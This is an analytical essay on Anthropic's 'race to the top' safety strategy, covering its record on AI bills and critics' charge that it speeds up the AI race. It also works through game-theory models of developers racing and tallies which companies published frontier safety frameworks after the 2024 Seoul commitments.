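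*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that early choices about governance can have lasting effects on a technology, but it recommends assessing risks early rather than waiting. Lawmakers can also let an agency update the details of a law. Under Anthropic's June proposal, an agency would review at least once a year which developers the law should cover. Hashim complained that the October draft never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

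Another objection is that laws tend to require only what companies already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that lawmakers built these laws around voluntary frameworks and let companies decide what the frameworks contain and check their own compliance. Adler has said that companies shouldn't evaluate themselves.

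A law requiring what most companies already do could still solve much of the adoption problem. In the invented example, making the two holdouts match the eight adopters would cut the yearly risk from 5.5 to 2 percent. But this works only if the law requires the practices that reduced the risk. If it just requires companies to publish a document and lets each one decide what goes in it, the holdouts can comply and remain almost as dangerous as before.

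David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects to having an AI regulator at all. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks thinks a licensing agency would leave models waiting in long queues and handicap the United States against China. Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Kahn replies that restaurants and carmakers still compete under safety rules, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to design proposals that burden frontier companies and spare smaller competitors.

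That answer addresses part of Sacks's complaint but makes the adoption problem harder. Under Anthropic's June proposal, a company could train a model above the computing threshold and still be exempt from every obligation if it earned and spent little enough. The exemption that protects small competitors would therefore also cover a small company that had a dangerous model and refused to adopt the safety practices.

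## The case that the strategy makes the race worse

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics share its fear of AI. They think the company should not build frontier models at all, and that its safety policies can't make up for how much it speeds up the race. Some in the AI safety movement call its founders "moderate accelerationists", meaning people who sped up AI while believing they were making it safer.

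### Adding a competitor

Amodei accepts this argument's premise, that a company has to stay competitive to influence its rivals. Anthropic therefore has to keep releasing models about as good as theirs, and each release gives them a reason to hurry. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and lawmaking, whether or not anyone copies Anthropic's safety practices. Dubach thinks rivals also become less willing to copy Anthropic as it competes for more of their revenue. But Amodei expects rivals to copy whatever wins customers, so Dubach's claim isn't obvious.

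The best evidence that Anthropic sped up a rival dates from before Anthropic had released a product. According to a Reuters report carried by Inside Retail, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumors in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and told his staff to release one as quickly as possible. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks later. Its officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, so the rumors may have brought the launch forward by three or four months. Anthropic was holding Claude back at the time, partly to avoid starting a race.

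Three or four months is a modest change, and OpenAI already had two chat projects under way. But ChatGPT's success persuaded Google, Meta and Chinese investors to put far more money into large language models, so that spending probably started earlier too because of the early launch.

The two companies have pushed each other ever since. Inside Retail reports that around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because OpenAI had done well with them. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool. OpenAI's executives called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call", according to Quartz, and narrowed the company's focus to coding and business customers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* describes OpenAI winding down its video app and web browser and shifting resources to its own coding agent.

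A company that closes a video app to work on coding may not speed up AI as a whole, but the shift probably matters more than most because coding agents help build the next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, credits Claude with more than 80 percent of the lines of code the company adds to its production systems. Anthropic also asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off on a detour. The best model beat the human choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The choice of moments favored the models, which did better only about 20 percent of the time at 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well. Even so, Anthropic concludes that AI already makes it move much faster.

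In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group fast.ai, suggests that the company with the best model could slow this process by not using it for frontier AI research while letting everyone else use it. Howard, who doesn't want a slowdown, says Anthropic has chosen the opposite. His rule wouldn't necessarily stop the frontier from advancing, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. But he is right that selling a leading model and using it to build the next one are separate decisions, and Anthropic could presumably do less of the latter for a while and still have customers and influence.

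Anthropic also seems to be bringing new money into the industry. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold for OpenAI. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. If Anthropic had only taken customers from OpenAI, combined growth would not have sped up like this. The extra revenue pays for more computing power, although without Anthropic another company might have found the same customers.

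### The frontier without Anthropic

The most important factual question between the two sides is how much of this would have happened anyway, which depends on what Anthropic's founders would have done instead.

Critics start with the Anthropic founders' years at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2020, he and three other future founders helped write a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computing power. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He planned to build the model fast, hold back its release and use the lead to make it safe. OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

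The usual defense is that someone else would soon have done the same. Hao's reporting weakens that defense. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but its leaders turned down a proposal to pool their computing power for one giant model, and Meta's leaders rejected a similar request. Both companies changed course after ChatGPT. An early Anthropic employee disputes the reliability of Hao's reporting on Anthropic. But if Hao is right about Google and Meta, a small group could advance the frontier considerably in 2020, and some critics guess that OpenAI advanced it by at least a few years. This counts against the judgment of Anthropic's founders more than against the race to the top, which they had not yet proposed.

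The effect of founding Anthropic is harder to estimate. If Amodei and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made the same advances there, with one less competitor to hurry them. If they had gone into safety research or campaigned for a slowdown, the frontier would probably have moved more slowly. Critics tend to compare Anthropic with a world in which its founders gave up frontier work, while defenders tend to compare it with one in which they did that work for someone else.

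Anthropic agrees that slowing AI down would likely be good if it could be done effectively, but says that a company that paused alone today would mainly change who was in front. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Verification is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that cheated could take the lead. The argument against pausing alone is much stronger than it would have been in 2021, because several companies now have the money, chips and knowledge to carry on without Anthropic.

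Critics reply that if a leading developer paused and gave up billions of dollars because it feared its own product, governments and employees at other companies might take the danger more seriously. One critic guesses that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, the world would gain five to ten years, because most other developers follow their lead. No leading developer has tried this, so neither side has much evidence. Other developers did rush into reasoning models after OpenAI demonstrated them, which supports the critics on one point, that leaders show everyone else where to invest.

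Some critics object to the strategy on ethical grounds, and would do so even if Anthropic had not sped up the race at all. They think it is wrong to build something with a substantial chance of killing everyone, even if a less careful company would otherwise build it, just as it is wrong to commit a murder that someone else would otherwise commit. Defenders answer that when extinction is possible, a company should do whatever makes it less likely.

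### Reassuring the public and lawmakers

A safety policy can also do harm by persuading people that the problem is under control. Lawmakers who believe this have less reason to act, and companies can point to their policies whenever someone proposes a law. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, made this charge in late February 2026, in an interview reprinted in Powered by AI's *The trap Anthropic built for itself*. He said that AI companies, especially OpenAI and Google DeepMind "but to some extent also Anthropic", had lobbied against regulation by asking people to trust them, and had then broken their promises. He included Anthropic even though his institute gives it its best grade.

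Others objected to the RSP itself when it came out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the name wrongly implied that a company clearly can scale responsibly. Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, said the approach left out core parts of ordinary risk management and made it easy for a company to promise more than it delivered. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf pointed to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than trying to certify vehicles in general.

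There is some evidence that a safety document can reassure people more than it should. In February 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report, an assessment of the overall risk from its models. METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated AI research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Someone who read only Anthropic's report could have come away too confident. But METR could not have criticized the argument in public if Anthropic had kept it private.

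Some supporters of RSPs recognized early that the policies could get in the way of regulation. Paul Christiano, who helped refine the idea of RSPs, wrote in 2023 that the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to volunteer. He said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder, but he expected them to make it easier. California and New York did later base disclosure laws on company frameworks.

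According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025), Anthropic said California's law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the RSP and weakened its pledge to pause. It did this openly, which is consistent with what it said about the law, but companies that must publish their commitments can evidently still weaken them.

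Opponents of regulation blame Anthropic for encouraging these laws. In October 2025, David Sacks, then at the White House, called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks had political reasons to exaggerate, but his complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic lulled lawmakers into inaction. Anthropic has also given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors, according to Fortune (2025).

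### Anthropic's record on state bills

The critics have a stronger case on particular bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. The bill would have let the state sue over an inadequate plan before anyone was hurt. In 2024, Anthropic declined to support the bill as written. It wanted the state to rely on penalties after a catastrophe, and it opposed giving a new agency power over safety standards. It argued that best practices did not exist yet, and mentioned that its own RSP was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous in many places when the company applied it to a product launch.

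Tegmark called Anthropic's amendments a cynical maneuver because they touched on the business of every legislative committee, giving each another chance to kill the bill. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei cautiously supported it in a letter to the governor, who vetoed it.

Anthropic's position on SB 1047 is the closest thing to direct evidence for the reassurance argument. The company had presented its RSP as a prototype for regulation, then cited its trouble with the RSP as a reason for the state to hold back. Anthropic may have been right, since few people knew better how unfinished the RSP was, but an outsider could fairly ask when the policy would be ready to serve as a model for regulation.

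The argument over New York's RAISE Act in 2025 was more bitter. After the legislature passed the bill, Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic who led its policy work, said that its definitions were unclear and that large fines for minor technical violations could threaten smaller companies. Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who wrote the bill, called this misleading because the bill covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for final training runs, and courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Clark also thought 72 hours was too short a deadline for reporting safety incidents, and Bores answered that financial companies already met the same deadline for cyberattacks.

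Bores made the stronger argument about small companies. Some critics concluded that nothing could justify Anthropic's place at the frontier if it used its influence this way, and they urged employees to quit if they worked on making its models more capable. Anthropic later supported the New York law.

Dubach recounts that in June 2025 Amodei opposed a federal proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. But he wanted any state laws to stay narrow and focus on transparency. That September, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, saying it had carefully considered the lessons from SB 1047. By July 2026, according to WIRED, the company was pushing states to adopt tougher rules than the 2025 laws it had supported.

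The proposal that Amodei promoted in June 2026 included giving the government power to block a dangerous release. That was much closer to the preventive enforcement that Anthropic had asked California to remove two years earlier. The weaker draft bill that leaked in October revived the suspicion that Anthropic asks for less once there is legislation to negotiate.

So Anthropic has usually supported regulation in principle, negotiated weaker versions of particular bills, and asked for more regulation as its models improved. This record doesn't show that safety frameworks delayed American law. Critics would need to find a bill that failed because lawmakers trusted the companies' own policies. SB 1047 is a poor example, because the legislature passed it after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks.

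### What could count against the theory

Dubach says the race to the top is "harder to falsify than it looks". When OpenAI publishes a framework like Anthropic's, supporters can count the resemblance as a success, although both companies may have been responding to the same regulators. He proposes comparing how quickly rivals adopt safety practices with how quickly frontier capabilities spread. He would conclude that the theory works if safety practices spread faster, and that it is a story Anthropic tells about itself if capabilities do. In May 2026 he thought the evidence leaned toward the second conclusion.

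This is a real test, but the result depends a lot on what counts as a safety practice. By Amodei's account, other companies followed the RSP within a few months, which is roughly how long Anthropic took to turn to reasoning models after OpenAI showed their promise. Someone who counted working safeguards, or promises that require sacrifice, might find that they spread much more slowly. Slow adoption would not prove that Anthropic does net harm, because a practice that spreads slowly can still prevent a disaster. To show net harm, the critics also need to estimate how much danger Anthropic's extra speed adds.

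If Anthropic's example is as powerful as Amodei believes, rivals should also find it easier to drop a commitment after Anthropic drops it. Supporters who credit Anthropic with the frameworks that rivals wrote after September 2023 should therefore accept that it bears some responsibility for pledges that rivals weakened after February 2026.

The critics' own theory has a similar weakness, since they can blame Anthropic for any model that a rival releases soon after a new Claude. The ChatGPT episode is better evidence than timing alone, because people familiar with the decision told reporters what had prompted it. If employees at OpenAI or Google said their company had built a safeguard because Claude had one, supporters would have equally good evidence for the race to the top.

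## When a competitor has reason to copy a safety practice

A company has reason to adopt a safety practice when B + P > C, where B is its private benefit from the practice, P is the penalty for being an exception among its competitors, and C is the cost. The benefit might be a more reliable product or fewer lawsuits. The penalty includes bad press, job applicants who go elsewhere, and awkward questions from officials. The cost includes staff, computing power, delay, and any customers who leave for a less careful rival.

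P usually grows as more companies adopt the practice. Nobody asks a company why it lacks a practice that no company has, but once eight of its nine competitors have adopted it, people expect an explanation. Karnofsky counts on this effect in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He admits that the text of Anthropic's policy doesn't force a Risk Report to be good, but he expects outsiders to compare companies' reports, so that a good one from Anthropic would put pressure on rivals that publish their own. He adds that the amount of pressure depends on how worried people are about AI in general.

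Suppose a practice costs a company $10 million a year and brings in $4.5 million, and each competitor that adopts it adds $1 million to the penalty for not adopting it. The company adopts once six competitors have, because 4.5 + 6 is more than 10. A company with the same benefit but a cost of $15 million never adopts, since the total is only $13.5 million even when all nine competitors have adopted. A fine of $2 million would then be enough to change its decision.

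### Why reliability spreads more easily than protection against catastrophe

A company benefits greatly from fixing faults that users notice, such as ChatGPT's flattery, so a fix can spread even if nobody criticizes the companies that lack it.

Protection against a rare catastrophe is harder to justify to shareholders, even if the company calculates the risk perfectly. Say a safeguard costs $10 million and removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. To society, the safeguard is worth $100 million, ten times its cost. But the shareholders of a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion, so to them it is worth at most $5 million.

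Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this point about liability in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They also noted that buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Buyers could wait to see which models fail, but that doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from being first to market, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make these companies pay for their failures.

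Some measures protect both the company and the public. A company that keeps thieves away from its model's weights is guarding its most valuable property, so it has a reason to do this even if no rival does. A filter against weapons advice does little for paying users, so it has to spread mostly through P or because managers care about the public for its own sake. Askell and colleagues think many managers do care, and treat the purely profit-driven company as a worst case.

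### Ten developers and a stalled practice

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) worked out how decisions of this kind add up across a group. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. (This is unrelated to the capability thresholds in safety frameworks.) His main example is a crowd of 100 people with riot thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with a threshold of 1, and the chain continues until all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot.

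Ten hypothetical developers each adopt a safety practice once a certain number of others have: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The first adopts it unprompted, and the next three follow in turn. Adoption then stalls at four developers, because the next two are each waiting for five others to adopt it.

If one of those two developers needed only four others to adopt first, it would adopt. The other would then follow, and then the developers waiting for six and seven would too. Adoption would stop again at eight, because the ninth developer is waiting for nine others. The tenth will never adopt, because it is waiting for more than the nine peers it has.

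The two industries differ by only one step in one company's threshold, so the outcomes don't show that the second cared twice as much about safety. Granovetter warned against this kind of inference. A stall at four doesn't show that the other six developers are indifferent. Which company changes also matters a great deal. Lowering the most reluctant developer's threshold from ten to six would achieve nothing while adoption is stuck at four.

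| Starting point | What changes | Adopters in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled at four | One of the four is a market leader, and the two developers waiting for five count it twice | Eight |
| Stalled at four | The developer waiting for nine adopts early for its own reasons, then drops the practice after the others have followed | Eight |
| Reached eight | The last developer to join drops the practice for good | Seven |
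| Reached eight | The first developer to adopt drops the practice for good | None |

The first row follows Granovetter, who let a friend's example count for more than a stranger's. The second row shows how a temporary adoption can have a permanent effect by carrying the practice across the gap. Such accidents may partly explain why Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds.

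In the last row, the first developer's departure leaves each of the other seven with only six fellow adopters. The developer that needs seven drops out, then the one that needs six, and so on until none are left. Granovetter called this kind of process a "reverse bandwagon". The collapse is total only because companies in the model drop a practice as readily as they adopt it. Once a company has built its filters and hired the staff, continuing costs less than starting did, so a real retreat should be slower and less complete. But the model gives reason to think that a leader's retreat from a commitment, such as Anthropic's in February 2026, matters more than a late adopter's.

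The example also assumes that each new adopter makes holding out less attractive, but the opposite may be true for some practices. If nine companies block a class of biology questions, researchers with harmless questions have a reason to switch to the tenth. The reward for holding out grows as more rivals adopt the practice, so it can spread to every company only if the penalty for holding out grows faster.

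### Models of companies that race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race in which developers choose how careful to be. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70 percent chance of success and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

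Skill is spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little. If there are n teams and none knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. At that level, the gain from a slightly better chance of winning exactly offsets the extra risk of disaster. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these results:

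| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows anyone's skill | Chance of disaster if every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility between them make disaster more likely, which supports the complaint that Anthropic did harm by adding a competitor. But the teams differ only in skill. The model doesn't include a newcomer that is more careful than the others and sets an example for them, so it can't test whether a race to the top would happen.

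In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that the number of companies matters. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and spreading the same resources over more companies shifts more of the total toward speed. Above a certain market size, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks) even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Mergers and binding commitments can help in some circumstances. Companies also have reasons to hurry besides rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the prize for beating others from impatience and from the danger that companies impose on one another.

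Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added promises to a race between two developers. Working safely costs more and takes longer, while working unsafely brings a risk of losing everything in a disaster. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing well. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, their formulas give three outcomes:

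- When the chance of disaster is below about 33 percent, the developers do better as a group by taking the risk, and they take it.
- Between about 33 and 78 percent, they would do better as a group by working safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway.
- Above about 78 percent, safe work spreads without any help.

Before the race, each developer can promise to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and a developer that then breaks it suffers a penalty that slows its work. This reduces unsafe behavior in the middle range, where the most successful developers are often those that promise, keep their promise if the other side also promises, and punish cheats. Some cheats survive when punishing them slows the punisher just as much. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results.

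The result is better evidence for mutual agreements with penalties than for Anthropic's approach of setting a good example. The RSP was a promise that Anthropic made alone, and no rival could slow it down for breaking it. Han and colleagues also count only the racers' losses. In their model, the unsafe developer loses its winnings in a disaster but the public is unharmed, so a 30 percent chance of disaster can be a risk worth taking.

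There is some evidence from experiments with people as well as from mathematical models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a typical game, in which a company moves 1 step by working safely or 1.5 by working unsafely, and each unsafe choice adds to the chance that it loses everything at the end. In another experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Experimental subjects aren't executives, but if companies behave the same way, the companies that are behind, which a careful leader most needs to persuade, may be the least willing to copy its safety practices.

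### When slowing down pays

In a newer model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies watch each other and can respond by speeding up or slowing down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading company gets ahead of that research. The companies care only about profit, but a disaster would end their profits permanently.

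Suppose a company's profits grow at a rate of 2 when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a rate of 1 when its rival's does. Safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. If both companies slow down to match it, each gives up 0.5 of profit growth. A leader that slows down alone gives up 1, because its rival doesn't slow down in return. Assume too that the risk of disaster, measured as a rate in the same units, is constant once the leader has passed the safe level. Then there are three cases:

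- Below 0.5, the companies race.
- Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or slow down together, and each outcome sustains itself.
- Above 1, a race by both can't last, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival won't.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety research moves at 90 percent of the companies' top speed, the two cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the companies need to slow down by only 10 percent to match it.

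Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its latest model can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, which Amodei promised to admit in September 2026, could help by revealing progress sooner.

Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety, and the rival cannot respond. Real companies release AI systems and react to one another many times a year, so the newer model is more realistic on this point.

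Being able to watch a rival can still make a company less willing to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study companies that can't restart once they stop racing. If each can quickly detect that the other has stopped, each may prefer to wait and stop second. If each thinks it fairly likely that the other will never stop, both race until disaster strikes.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

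People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a coordination game, each player wants to match the other. In the stag hunt, a common example, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to chase rabbits should chase rabbits too.

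An August 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows how the risk of disaster can turn the first game into the second. To illustrate its argument with numbers, suppose each side values winning the race at 1, losing at −1, and a disaster at −9. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win.

| What happens | Value to a company if the chance of disaster is 5% | Value if it is 20% |
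|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and its rival pauses | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It pauses and its rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5 percent, building is the better choice whether the rival pauses or builds. At 20 percent, building is better only if the rival builds, so the two sides could keep to a joint pause if each trusted the other to do so. The threshold is 10 percent, but it would be higher for players who valued winning more. One commenter pointed out that someone who hoped AI would save them from aging and death might value winning a great deal.

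Askell and colleagues compare the expected value of cooperating and not cooperating, given how likely a company thinks its rival is to cooperate. With the numbers in the table and a 20 percent chance of disaster, a company should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 44 percent likely to pause. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, the company shouldn't pause even if it is certain its rival will, unless the payoffs change, for example through a penalty for building. Askell and colleagues add that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way around. Repeated dealings also encourage cooperation, because a company that exploits its rival today can expect retaliation later.

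Some leaders describe preferences that fit the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh report that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Making such statements requires little of either man, and a universal pause would leave both their companies near the front.

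Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, and that the present situation doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma either. His reason is that some companies not far behind the frontier, which he doesn't name, would see a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning."

That reason isn't quite enough for Karnofsky's conclusion, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also see the other side's restraint as an opportunity. The game differs from a prisoner's dilemma only if these companies would rather have everyone race than have everyone pause. When both players have this preference, game theorists call the game deadlock. Trust and monitoring don't give a company with that preference a reason to stop. Karnofsky probably has something like this preference in mind, and it is plausible for a company slightly behind the leaders,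 since a universal pause would keep it behind.

Even so, a company that takes advantage of a pause may still be willing to cooperate. When the two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* end up slowing down together, the one behind first races until it catches up, while the leader waits. A real rival might use Anthropic's pause to catch up and then stop, or it might keep going and take the lead, and Anthropic would have to pause before it found out which.

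This problem is much smaller for practices that burden a developer little. No company can gain much ground while a rival writes a Risk Report, so a developer that would exploit a pause might still publish its own report. Karnofsky says he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", which means looking for practices with a low C in the adoption condition. If he is right about the holdouts, the race to the top could still spread reports and filters, but probably not pauses.

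### What the models leave out

Granovetter objected to explaining crowds with two-player games, because such explanations work only if everyone has the same preferences. His objection also applies to the argument over the prisoner's dilemma, because developers' preferences may differ. One may want to race whatever happens, another may want to do what the others do, and a third may prefer a world in which nobody pauses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race between the United States and China, acknowledges a similar limit. Its model has two identical players, although private companies and smaller states may also be in the race.

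That model also takes the speed of safety research as given, as do Fudenberg and Koh, and the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* do no safety research. Supporters of the race to the top expect a leader to invent protections and show how they work, which would make them easier for rivals to adopt. This would lower C for rivals in the adoption condition, and it could lead the fifth developer in the threshold example to adopt. The race models leave out this effect, which is one of the main ways the strategy is supposed to work, so their more pessimistic results don't refute it. The threshold model doesn't support the strategy either, because nobody has measured real developers' thresholds.

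In most of these models, it is also easier to tell who is cooperating than it is in the AI industry. Askell and colleagues concede that real companies cooperate to different degrees, and that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement. Companies are penalized for being exceptions only if they look like exceptions. A company can often avoid the penalty by publishing a document, which takes less effort than the work the document describes. The number of developers with a safety framework could therefore rise to eight out of ten while the number providing the protections it promises stays at four.

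## How far safety frameworks spread, and what caused it

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by March 2025, eighteen months after Anthropic published the first. When METR updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that December, it counted the same twelve.

| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
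| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Magic, an American coding start-up | July 2024 | 10 |
| Naver, a Korean internet company | Mid-2024 | About 10 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi | February 2025 | 17 |
| Cohere, a Canadian AI company | February 2025 | 17 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 17 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | 17 |
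| Nvidia | By March 2025 | 18 at most |

Amodei's claim that the other companies all followed within a few months fits OpenAI and, more loosely, Google DeepMind. It is wrong for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which took over a year longer than that. METR had more modestly hoped that more than one developer would soon have a reasonably strong policy. That happened in December 2023, if OpenAI's first framework counts as reasonably strong.

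The figure of twelve depends on judgment calls. METR includes Cohere's framework, which mostly covers risks to Cohere's business customers, but leaves out a Samsung document about on-device AI. A published framework also may not contain much. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve, and the median score was about 18 percent.

The table also shows that companies adopted frameworks at an uneven pace. Five companies had one at the end of 2024. In a November 2025 update to their report, Bengio and colleagues correctly noted that the number had more than doubled during the year, but the whole increase came in the first three months.

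### The promise in Seoul

Most of the companies that published in early 2025 had a date to meet. The British and South Korean governments held a summit on AI safety in May 2024, and sixteen companies there agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each company also promised to:

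- assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
- explain how its protections would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model crossed one
- give people inside the company the responsibility and resources to carry this out
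- tell the public how it was keeping the commitments, and what part outsiders such as governments and academics played

Sixteen companies jointly committed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risks below their thresholds. On paper, this pause commitment is close to what Anthropic had said in 2023 would start a race to the top.

But each company chose its own thresholds, so a company that set them high enough could promise to stop without ever expecting to. Companies could also change their approach if they explained the change in public. The text set no penalty for breaking the promise and named nobody to judge whether a company had kept it. The text applied only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available, so a company that trailed the leaders could argue that it had nothing to publish yet.

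Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. The British government added them to its list on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit opened. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all twenty signatories and describes what each had done by late 2025.

| What the company had published | Original sixteen | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| A framework that METR counts | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
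| A related document that METR doesn't count | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Neither | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |

### Who met the deadline

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. By METR's count, ten of the original sixteen had published a framework by the end of that month, and six had missed the deadline: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. A looser count could also include IBM, which had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, for a total of twelve.

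The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, applied a stricter standard and found that ten of the sixteen signatories had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published something. xAI had called its document a draft and didn't release a finished version until August. The Midas Project gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B−.

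Between six and twelve of the sixteen companies kept their promise to publish a safety framework, depending on how much a document has to contain to count. Ten of sixteen is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. But publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to keep, since a company can do it without changing how it builds its models.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before they signed the Seoul pledge, so the other thirteen signatories are a better test of its effect. Only Naver published one in the eight months after Seoul. Six more companies published theirs in February 2025, and the remaining six still had not by the end of that year.

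### The count since Paris

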